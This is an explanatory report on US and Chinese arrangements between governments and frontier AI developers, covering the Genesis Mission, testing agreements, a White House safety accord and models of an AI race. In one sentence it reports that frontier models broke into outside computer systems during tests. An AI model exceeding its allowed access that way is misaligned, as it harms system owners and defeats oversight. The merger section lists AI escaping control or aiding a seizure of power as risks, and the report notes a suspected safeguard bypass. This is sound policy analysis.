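# Government-linked consortia of AI developers and the strategic value of a national lead in AI

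## AI developers, governments and national leads: the basic ideas

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Private companies build nearly all of them. Since 2023, the American government has built closer ties with these companies through reporting rules, testing agreements, research consortia and military contracts. Its motives include safety and rivalry with China. Many politicians in Washington believe that the United States is ahead in AI and must stay ahead, and some expect the lead to increase American military power.

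In this debate, a country's lead is how long its best models appear before a rival's models of equal capability, usually measured in months. A developer consortium is a standing arrangement in which several AI developers pool resources, access or commitments, with a government as organiser or partner. It is still unclear whether consortia help a country gain a lead, and whether a lead would make it more powerful.

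### Why companies build the models

A model of this kind consists of a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that runs them. In training, the developer feeds the model text, code and images and adjusts the weights in tiny steps until the outputs improve. Training takes enormous computing power, known in the industry as "compute", and so does serving the finished model to customers. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

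The cost of compute explains much of companies' lead over governments in AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about fifteen times the $3.3 billion or so that the US government put into AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. Segal contrasts AI with nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, where public money drove the discoveries.

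Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, shows that industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. ("Notable" refers to a hand-picked list kept by Epoch AI, which doesn't include every model.) A rich state could pay OpenAI's costs, but it would still lack the engineers and the knowledge of how the models behave, most of which is held inside the labs. It would also lack a billion users to help cover the cost.

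Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, and the weights fit on a handful of disks. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights secret and sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send requests and receive answers. Stanford HAI counted 45 of the 95 notable models as available this way. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and cannot take them back afterward. A rival without the weights can still imitate a strong model through distillation, which involves sending it many questions, recording the answers, and training another model to give similar ones. The copy is imperfect, but the rival avoids much of the original research.

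### What a state has that a company lacks

A government holds secret data that no company may lawfully collect, and its security services know who is trying to break into AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI developers, proposes that the agencies share this intelligence and stage mock attacks on the companies' defences. It also describes the US Department of Energy's national laboratories as a natural place to start building secure computing sites. A company that expects foreign spies to try to steal its model weights has good reason to want all of this. It also needs permits and electricity for its data centres, and the state can help or hinder it in getting them.

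Governments also have legal powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president make demands of private industry in the name of national defence, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to require safety-test results from developers of powerful models. Governments can also impose export controls, which limit selling or giving technology to foreigners. And they have armed forces and intelligence agencies that want to use the models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic can build a model that finds such weaknesses but has no legal authority to exploit them.

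In exchange, governments mostly want to know about AI models before they are released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies run only internally, expects officials to ask above all for visibility into those models, because a state cannot protect or plan around a model it does not know about.

### From promises to nationalisation

Nearly all arrangements between governments and AI companies so far fall somewhere between leaving a company free and seizing it, the two cases that public argument often contrasts. The Cairo Review suggests asking who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision.

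The loosest arrangements are voluntary commitments, which are public promises to test models or report on them. A company that breaks one loses little besides its reputation. A testing agreement goes further and gives a government body access to the model itself, often before release. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day window for such access, but it is less clear how voluntary this is in practice. Around the same time, the government brought about a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 over a suspected way to bypass its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now routinely expect early access.

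Members of a resource-sharing consortium contribute computing time, data, staff or security. The main American example is the Genesis Mission Consortium, centred on the US Department of Energy. Defence contracts differ because the military comes to depend on a product whose supplier may object to how it is used. Anthropic worked for the Pentagon but excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, even while, as Segal notes, Claude was supporting American operations in Iran.

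A national project is a still tighter arrangement, in which a single government-led effort concentrates a country's frontier AI development. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists several routes to a national project: the US government could take over the existing developers, start its own project, or form a partnership with the companies. It adds that a successful project would probably have to stop unauthorised development elsewhere, which makes it a much larger undertaking than a consortium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours partnership because companies would fight a state-run project that shut them out of the frontier, and the government needs their cooperation. The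 companies must therefore be able to profit.

Nationalisation, where the state takes ownership, is the most extreme form of government involvement. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent federal stake in the top American AI firms, and R Street, a think tank opposed to state control of the industry, complains that the idea has found an ally in President Trump. But ownership may matter less than it seems. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of the policy levers open to Washington, concludes that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It can get many of those through contracts, security rules and export law without taking ownership.

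China's government can steer its AI companies through model registration, data rules, state purchasing and the allocation of compute, so it has little need to seize them. The Cairo Review argues that seizure could drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable. Observers disagree about how much the government steers these companies into military work. Segal describes a decade of "military-civil fusion" that speeds the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces, with the Communist Party clearly in command. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry. Both could be right, since Beijing may have the power to direct companies into military work without having used it.

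### Ahead in what?

When politicians say that a country leads in AI, they may mean that it has the best model, the most compute, or the widest use, and a country can lead in one of these without leading in the others.

When people talk about a national lead in AI, most mean that one country has the best model. Quartz, summarising the Stanford survey, reported that the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. A gap in points doesn't directly show how long the rival needs to close it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) converts points to time on Epoch's own index, where an average gap of 8 points behind the leading closed models corresponded to about four months. Counts of notable models don't measure whose best model is better, and they differ even between versions of the same survey. The Stanford report lists 50 American and 30 Chinese releases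 in 2025, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35.

The American lead is far larger in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Measured by ownership, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips and foreign computers that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

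A country's AI labs also use only part of its compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for five leading American developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Google's whole fleet, of which its AI lab uses only a part, was around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world total. The five labs together therefore used under a third of the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top labs could take a much larger share within a few years. A government that wanted to speed up one project could try to redirect existing chips as well as buy new ones.

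The United States does not lead in AI adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1%. The United States was 21st with 31.3%, and China had 16.4%. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's next edition, reports that the American share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, with the rank unchanged.

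The figure for China is somewhat doubtful. Microsoft takes usage data from its own products and adjusts it for market share and internet access, a method that probably works worst where people use domestic apps on domestic devices. By its estimate, China gained 0.1 percentage points in a quarter when South Korea gained 6.4.

The share of people who have tried a chatbot is also a poor measure of AI adoption in factories or armies. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared 1,181 Chinese and American AI firms. Chinese firms were more common in robotics, manufacturing and transport, and American firms in software, health care and scientific research (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). For military purposes, the relevant measure is fielding time, the time between a model gaining a capability and armed forces using it in operations.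 A country with a four-month lead in models and a two-year fielding time may gain nothing from its lead if its rival fields faster.

### Real and perceived leads

No government observes the real lead. Officials form a belief about it, the perceived lead, from test scores, company announcements, intelligence reports and each other's speeches. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that existing measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Secrecy makes the lead harder to judge, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models, and a lab may have something better that it has not released. Foreign intentions are even harder to judge. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a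 study of how the idea of a race shapes AI law, notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's aims from public messages and successive drafts of rules, because the deliberations are closed.

The same situation supports very different beliefs about who is ahead. Quartz wrote in 2026 that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". That September, President Trump said, "We are leading China, and all others". Decision-makers can act only on what they believe, so the perceived lead, right or wrong, drives budgets, export rules and alliances. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents this effect on regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of the need to beat China, while OpenAI's chief executive asked for rules that would not slow American companies down.

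Some researchers think the race is largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the idea of a US-China contest for dominance began as a fiction, that almost only Westerners promote its stronger forms, and that many of them stand to profit from it. According to this argument, the actual race is between American companies. The point about motives is fair, but if both governments come to believe they are in a race, the effects are much the same as if they were. The Cairo Review describes how this could happen. Chinese analysts take the ties between American labs and the Pentagon as proof of a state weapons effort, while American analysts assume that Chinese labs are nationalised in all but name, and each side then has a reason to pull its own labs closer. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of AI letting a rival strike first could make a state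 quick to attack in a crisis, even if no such strike is possible.

### The chain of claims

The case for bringing AI labs together to gain a national advantage rests on three claims, each of which depends on the one before. First, joining forces must produce a lead or protect an existing one. Second, that lead must yield a military advantage. Third, the advantage must last long enough to win a war, deter one, or, most ambitiously, reach a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so large that one actor can impose its will on all others. Any of these can fail on its own. For example, a merged project might move more slowly than the competing companies it replaced, or procurement delays might leave a real lead unused while a rival copies the model.

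Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this subject. Agreements and official documents establish what labs and governments have promised each other, but they are poor evidence that the promises were kept. Theoretical work can show what would follow if, for example, AI sped up its own development, though its conclusions are only as reliable as that assumption. Benchmarks come closest to measuring a lead in models, but they cover only released models and the tasks chosen for testing. In scenarios and simulation games, experts or officials play out a crisis. Their choices are informative about how people reason under pressure, but much less so about how likely the crisis is.

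Historical cases have known winners and known delays, but they involve technologies that differ from AI in ways that are hard to weigh. Reports from the field bear most directly on military advantage, but armed forces choose what to publish and seldom publish their failures. Records of theft, smuggling and distillation show how a lead shrinks, but they include only detected cases and so give only a minimum estimate of the losses.

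## Documents: what AI labs have agreed with governments

The leading American AI developers have entered three main arrangements with the US government: a research programme called the Genesis Mission, a set of testing agreements, and a safety accord with the White House. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI take part in all three. They joined voluntarily, and no published term requires a developer to show its model weights or training methods to a competitor.

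### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by an executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the work it assigns is narrower than the comparison suggests. The Department of Energy must build a computing platform that links its supercomputers, cloud services and robotic laboratories with the federal government's scientific datasets. Researchers will use the platform to train "scientific foundation models", which specialise in fields such as materials or biology, and to build AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that test hypotheses and run experiments. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the platform to address, and 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate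 a first version on one of them.

The order provided no new money, and its main spending provisions depend on "available appropriations", meaning funds that Congress has already approved. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. As LawAI, a legal research group, points out, an executive order cannot itself supply new funding or legal authority, so the mission depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners. The order told the energy secretary to set the terms for those partners by writing standard agreements on sharing data and models and deciding who would own the resulting inventions.

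The first partners signed within a month. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, but not Meta. It also lists the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, several cloud companies, and Palantir, which sells data software to the military. Each organisation signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that usually binds neither side. Some already had projects with the department, while others had only answered a public call for interest.

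The companies' promises varied a good deal. Anthropic offered its Claude models and a dedicated engineering team to build agents and other tools for the national laboratories, according to EnergyNow (2025). The start-ups Cerebras and Groq offered chips. OpenAI was already working with the laboratories, and in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) it described its new memorandum as one "to explore opportunities" for further work. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that Radical AI, a small company, had negotiated with the department to customise its memorandum, so the 24 memorandums are probably not identical. The department's announcement names the signatories but doesn't include the documents or give any exit terms. A company that has only agreed to explore opportunities can presumably withdraw at any time.

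In February 2026 the department gave the partners a permanent organisation, the Genesis Mission Consortium. The consortium matches members with each other, publicises funding opportunities and hosts meetings, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). Its four working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing, and robotics. TechWerx, an outside body managed by the research institute RTI International, administers the consortium. RTI describes the working groups as a way for members to team up "under future project agreements", so membership seems to commit a company to very little until it signs a separate contract for a particular project.

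By July the members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. The Department of Energy (2026) announced those numbers together with more than $800 million in pledges from partners. In October the White House announced a much larger sum, $2.4 billion from 11 partners, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million. It is unclear whether the October total includes the July pledges, or how many years the companies will take to deliver.

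Most of this isn't cash. The October pledges consist of AI tools and compute credits, and a credit is a right to use the giver's own product, which can cost the giver much less than its stated value. OpenAI itemised its July pledge in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026). It promised $4 million of access to Codex, its programming tool, for about 2,000 researchers, and $3 million of model use for two large research campaigns, one of them a search for better superconductors. It also offered researchers up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million, a 75 percent discount. These items have a face value of up to $17 million. The October figure was more than ten times as large, but equal to only 0.4 percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The whole $2.4 billion would cover about 18 days of that spending.

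In return, thousands of government scientists will learn to work with the companies' products, and some public research money goes directly to the companies. Wilkinson notes that large teams applying to a $293 million funding round had to include a private partner, and that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. By October the portfolio had grown to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for all AI.) That month the department also announced $159 million for a second phase of larger projects, as Graham (2026) reported in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

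### Who owns the results

The most detailed public terms are in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), templates for the teams that receive Genesis funding. An "other transaction" is a contract outside the ordinary rules for government purchases and grants. The templates are good evidence of what the department wants, although negotiators can change them and they don't govern the memorandums or consortium membership.

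Each party keeps what it develops alone, and the parties jointly own what they develop together. The rules are more flexible for fine-tuned models, which a team makes by training an existing model further on its own data. The weights can belong to whoever did the training or to both parties, or the government laboratory can own the architecture and code while the company owns the task-specific weights. The government always keeps a free, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt the copyrightable results, but it must respect a five-year protection period for data that the parties mark as protected.

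The terms for technology that a company brings to a project matter more for a national lead. Other team members may use such "background" models only for the project, under a licence that the company can revoke, and they need a new licence to continue afterwards. If Anthropic puts Claude into a project, neither the laboratory nor a rival company on the team gains a lasting claim to it. To protect the government's data, teams may use only outside AI services that they have approved in advance and that have controls against retaining the data or training on it. A developer therefore can't use a Genesis project to get federal data for its next commercial model.

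Either side can leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. The department can also end a project that misses a milestone, and a review after six months determines whether each team continues.

The templates also include terms meant to keep the results under American control. Foreign organisations can't take part without a waiver, and the work must take place in the United States. For two years after a project ends, the team needs the department's approval before it gives unpublished data or intellectual property to any foreign-controlled entity. The ban on giving them to entities under Chinese, Russian, North Korean, Iranian or Belarusian control has no end date. But both rules exempt intellectual property that a team licenses free to the general public, as with open-source software. A team that may not sell its model to a Chinese company could therefore still release it free to the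 public, including Chinese companies, if it passed the safety and export reviews that the templates require before release. The department seems to want some publication, since the news list on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) includes the launch of a Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026.

### Nuclear laboratories and budget fights

National security is one of the mission's three stated aims, along with energy and scientific discovery. When the department announced the 24 memorandums in December 2025, it was also inviting companies to propose "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". OpenAI has installed reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for all the NNSA laboratories to share.

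Very little is public about the terms of this work. The sample agreements cover unclassified research and state that the recipient will not get access to classified information, so work on nuclear weapons must proceed under other contracts. In its announcement, OpenAI said that its models run on Venado, but not what they are used for there or whether it has accepted or refused particular uses.

The budget is also in dispute. The executive order brought no new funds, so the department has to pay for Genesis from money that Congress grants it, and there have been reports that it is taking this money from other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, rejected those reports in an interview (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). If those reports are right, part of the new AI research replaces other science, and the country gains less than the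 list of projects suggests. The energy secretary must give the president a yearly report on measurable results, with the first due in November 2026, but the order does not require its publication.

### Testing agreements

Genesis lets government scientists use AI models, while the testing agreements let officials find out what the models can do. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the testing body inside the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI lab), Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wrote in the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that the parties have since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

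The companies give CAISI access to models before release, and often to versions with weakened or missing safeguards. Evaluators need these versions because a finished model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even if it could carry one out. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

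In return, the companies get expert feedback on dangerous abilities and a single point of contact in the government, while officials get early warning. NIST also says the agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition," so the tests probably shape what officials believe about the American lead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI has also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

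These agreements are loose on paper. A government spokesperson described the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to Axios as memorandums of understanding. The NIST announcement mentions no penalty for a company that stops cooperating, no power to block a release, and no notice period for leaving. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department took down a page about the new agreements shortly after publishing it, and links the removal to an unresolved debate inside the administration about how to handle powerful models.

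### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader and shorter, with one page of text and a second for signatures. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, after several of these companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.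 The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared safety standards.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies benefit because Washington has for now chosen self-regulation over new rules, although the text leaves room for later legislation. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the matter as largely settled. A company could leave without following any procedure, but it would probably lose goodwill at the White House.

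In December, after a government task force met the companies, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the board reviews are also set for January. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because by February anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge from outside, because the companies hire the auditors themselves and press accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish the findings.

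### Consortia for export

The administration has also invited companies to form consortia for selling AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, set up the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies can propose packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the federal help it wants. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic backing. Members must still comply with export controls.

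These consortia support a lead in foreign adoption rather than in model quality. If a foreign government's hospitals and ministries rely on American chips and models, switching to Chinese ones later becomes expensive. That may preserve American market share and influence even if Chinese models catch up in quality. Foreign adoption helps improve the best American model only through the revenue it brings in.

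### How the government compelled

The American government has also used legal compulsion. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. Yet the presidential order of the same month, which set up the voluntary 30-day window, expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

One of the models was Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The reasons for the decision remain partly secret, but the Cairo Review cites public reports that the warning about Fable 5's safeguards came from Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions, and that officials had given it no specifics. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision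 together because nobody had settled who has the authority to make it.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Besides the Anthropic case, it cites OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The argument describes developers' incentives well. Because the government has already pulled one company's best products off the market for almost three weeks, every other developer has reason to consult officials before a launch and agree to their requests, even if the order calls this voluntary.

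Calling this a "system" may be too generous, though. An applicant for an ordinary license can look up the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, and appeal a refusal. AI developers have no comparable public process. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the voluntary framework operates. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies one standard to all developers or negotiates case by case. Case-by-case negotiation would be especially worrying for Anthropic because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

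The episode also suggests that the other agreements may be harder to leave than their terms imply. A company can quit a Genesis project on 30 days' notice, and it could probably end CAISI testing with a letter. But the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, also administers export controls, so a developer that withdrew from testing would have to consider how the department might respond to its next release.

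### China's arrangements

In China, model registration and the data rules are compulsory, so a company can avoid them only by leaving the market. The government also uses money and infrastructure to draw companies into its plans. The Cairo Review describes how the agency that supervises China's large state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in computing centres, support open-source AI and help coordinate work on robots. The current five-year plan provides for state purchases and leasing of compute, for model evaluation, and for national monitoring of computing resources. A private lab that needs chips therefore has good reason to cooperate, even without an order.

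Chinese companies have formed their own alliances within this system. Reuters reported in July 2025 that developers and chip makers had announced a Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance at a conference in Shanghai. Its members include the model developer StepFun and the chip makers Huawei, Biren and Moore Threads. A second alliance brings together developers such as SenseTime and MiniMax with other chip makers. It is under Shanghai's general chamber of commerce, a business association under Communist Party leadership. American export controls are much of the reason for these alliances. Most AI software runs best on Nvidia's chips, and Chinese firms that can't rely on getting them have to make their models work on domestic ones. The cooperation is between suppliers and customers, and developers such as StepFun and MiniMax still compete with each other.

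China's military-civil fusion has no close American counterpart, since it applies to the whole economy and doesn't depend on a contract with each company. Official Chinese statements on military AI give the state final authority. Anthropic could set limits on military use in its dealings with the Pentagon and defend them in public, but according to The Cairo Review, a Chinese lab has no equivalent "moral veto". Official policy documents aren't enough to determine how much military work Chinese labs do, because Beijing may disclose less of it than Washington does.

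### Do any of them pool frontier training?

To pool frontier training, developers would have to combine their chips for a single large training run, share the weights of their best models, or tell each other the research methods that improve those models. None of the published documents provides for any of this between leading labs in either country. Under the CAISI agreements, each company deals with the government separately. The accord's regular meetings concern safety standards, and the export packages combine finished products. The American companies do work together against distillation by outsiders, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

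Genesis comes closest, because its platform can support large-scale training and its teams can jointly own the models they make. One passage in the sample agreements describes the purpose as developing "self-improving AI models". But the planned models are for science, the companies' own models stay under revocable licences, and the pledged credits are a tiny fraction of what one lab spends on compute in a year. A programme like this could help American scientists get more out of frontier AI, which may matter a great deal for the economy and eventually for weapons research. It is unlikely to widen the gap between the best American and Chinese general-purpose models by much.

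There could be closer cooperation that isn't public. CAISI's agreements extend to classified work, and the terms on which OpenAI's models run at Los Alamos are undisclosed. Even so, it seems unlikely that companies have secretly merged their frontier training. That would tie up hundreds of thousands of chips they need for paying customers, and hundreds of engineers at rival firms would have to keep quiet. A smaller classified project, in which one company adapts its model for one agency, would be far easier to hide.

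## Theory: arguments for and against merging labs into one project

No published agreement pools frontier training, so the case for pooling it rests on theory. Researchers have drawn up designs for a merged project, modelled AI races mathematically, and argued about how a merger would affect safety, security, political power and relations with China. Most have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass human ability.

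### Three designs

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a US national project mainly to warn against it. The institute is a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. In the project, the US government would either merge American developers, perhaps with some friendly foreign ones, or back a single developer. The government would control the project and use AI to automate AI research, hoping to pull far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan has no built-in rule for when to stop. The researchers want the project to switch to enforcing a worldwide halt if it proves too dangerous, but they don't say how its leaders would recognise that.

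They list seven ways the project could fail. The American lead could be too small, dangerous abilities could spread to terrorists, a war could break out, or progress could stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI could also escape human control, fail to deliver a decisive advantage, or help someone in the government seize power. If these risks were independent, a project with a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding all seven. But several of the dangers also exist if the labs stay separate. The researchers rate the risk of losing control as high either way. They think a national project would make misuse by outsiders less likely than it is under today's light regulation, but would make war and authoritarian rule more likely.

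*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a merger safer, without taking a position on whether merging is wise. In its scenario, the US government would bring AGI development under its direct control, but Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the largest models. The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before staff start using the model internally, and before the model gets access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority.

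Any technical employee could also halt a training run immediately, as a Toyota worker can stop the production line, though a longer pause would need approval from senior staff and eventually the board. The president could order a halt too. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model by the time the project can train one. Under the proposed rules, the project would then have to stop, possibly for years. A president and Congress would probably not respect such a rule if they believed China was a few months behind.

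*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The allies might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the companies might include Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the other partners, who could withdraw. The partners would start with one shared computing cluster and one pilot model, then decide every year or two whether to pay for the next generation. This regular decision is the closest the proposal comes to a stopping rule, and it depends mostly on whether the last stage went well. The closest precedent is the US-led F-35 fighter programme, which allies help fund and which is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

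### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

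Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. The leader's AI then works with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Alternatively, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *d*, and that is also its expected payoff. Overtaking therefore pays when

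*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so there is a 75 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could expect 0.1 from losing and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and *e* = 0.2, the leader can choose full safety, because the follower expects 0.8 from losing and can't do better by overtaking.

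The number of teams matters because the leader's advantage is usually smaller when more teams compete. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 0.6 and a rivalry level *e* of 0.8, the average lead *d* is 0.1 among five teams and 0.2 between two, so the chance of disaster falls from 87.5 percent to 75 percent. The model shows why a larger lead and milder rivalry should make the leader more careful, but these percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure *d* or *e* for real labs.

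### What a merger changes in the model

Merging teams can help by removing close rivals and by giving former competitors a share in the result, so that they mind less who succeeds first. Armstrong and colleagues call merging the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

But the effect of a national merger depends heavily on who the closest rival is. The original model gives every team the same enmity, *e*, but it is easy to vary. Suppose a second American lab trails the leader by 0.1 and has an *e* of 0.2, while a Chinese lab trails by 0.2 and has an *e* of 0.8. The American follower would tolerate a safety level of up to 0.5 before trying to overtake, but the Chinese lab would tolerate only 0.25, so the leader has to choose 0.25. If the two American labs merge and become no more capable, the leader's safety stays at 0.25, because the Chinese lab was already the one limiting it.

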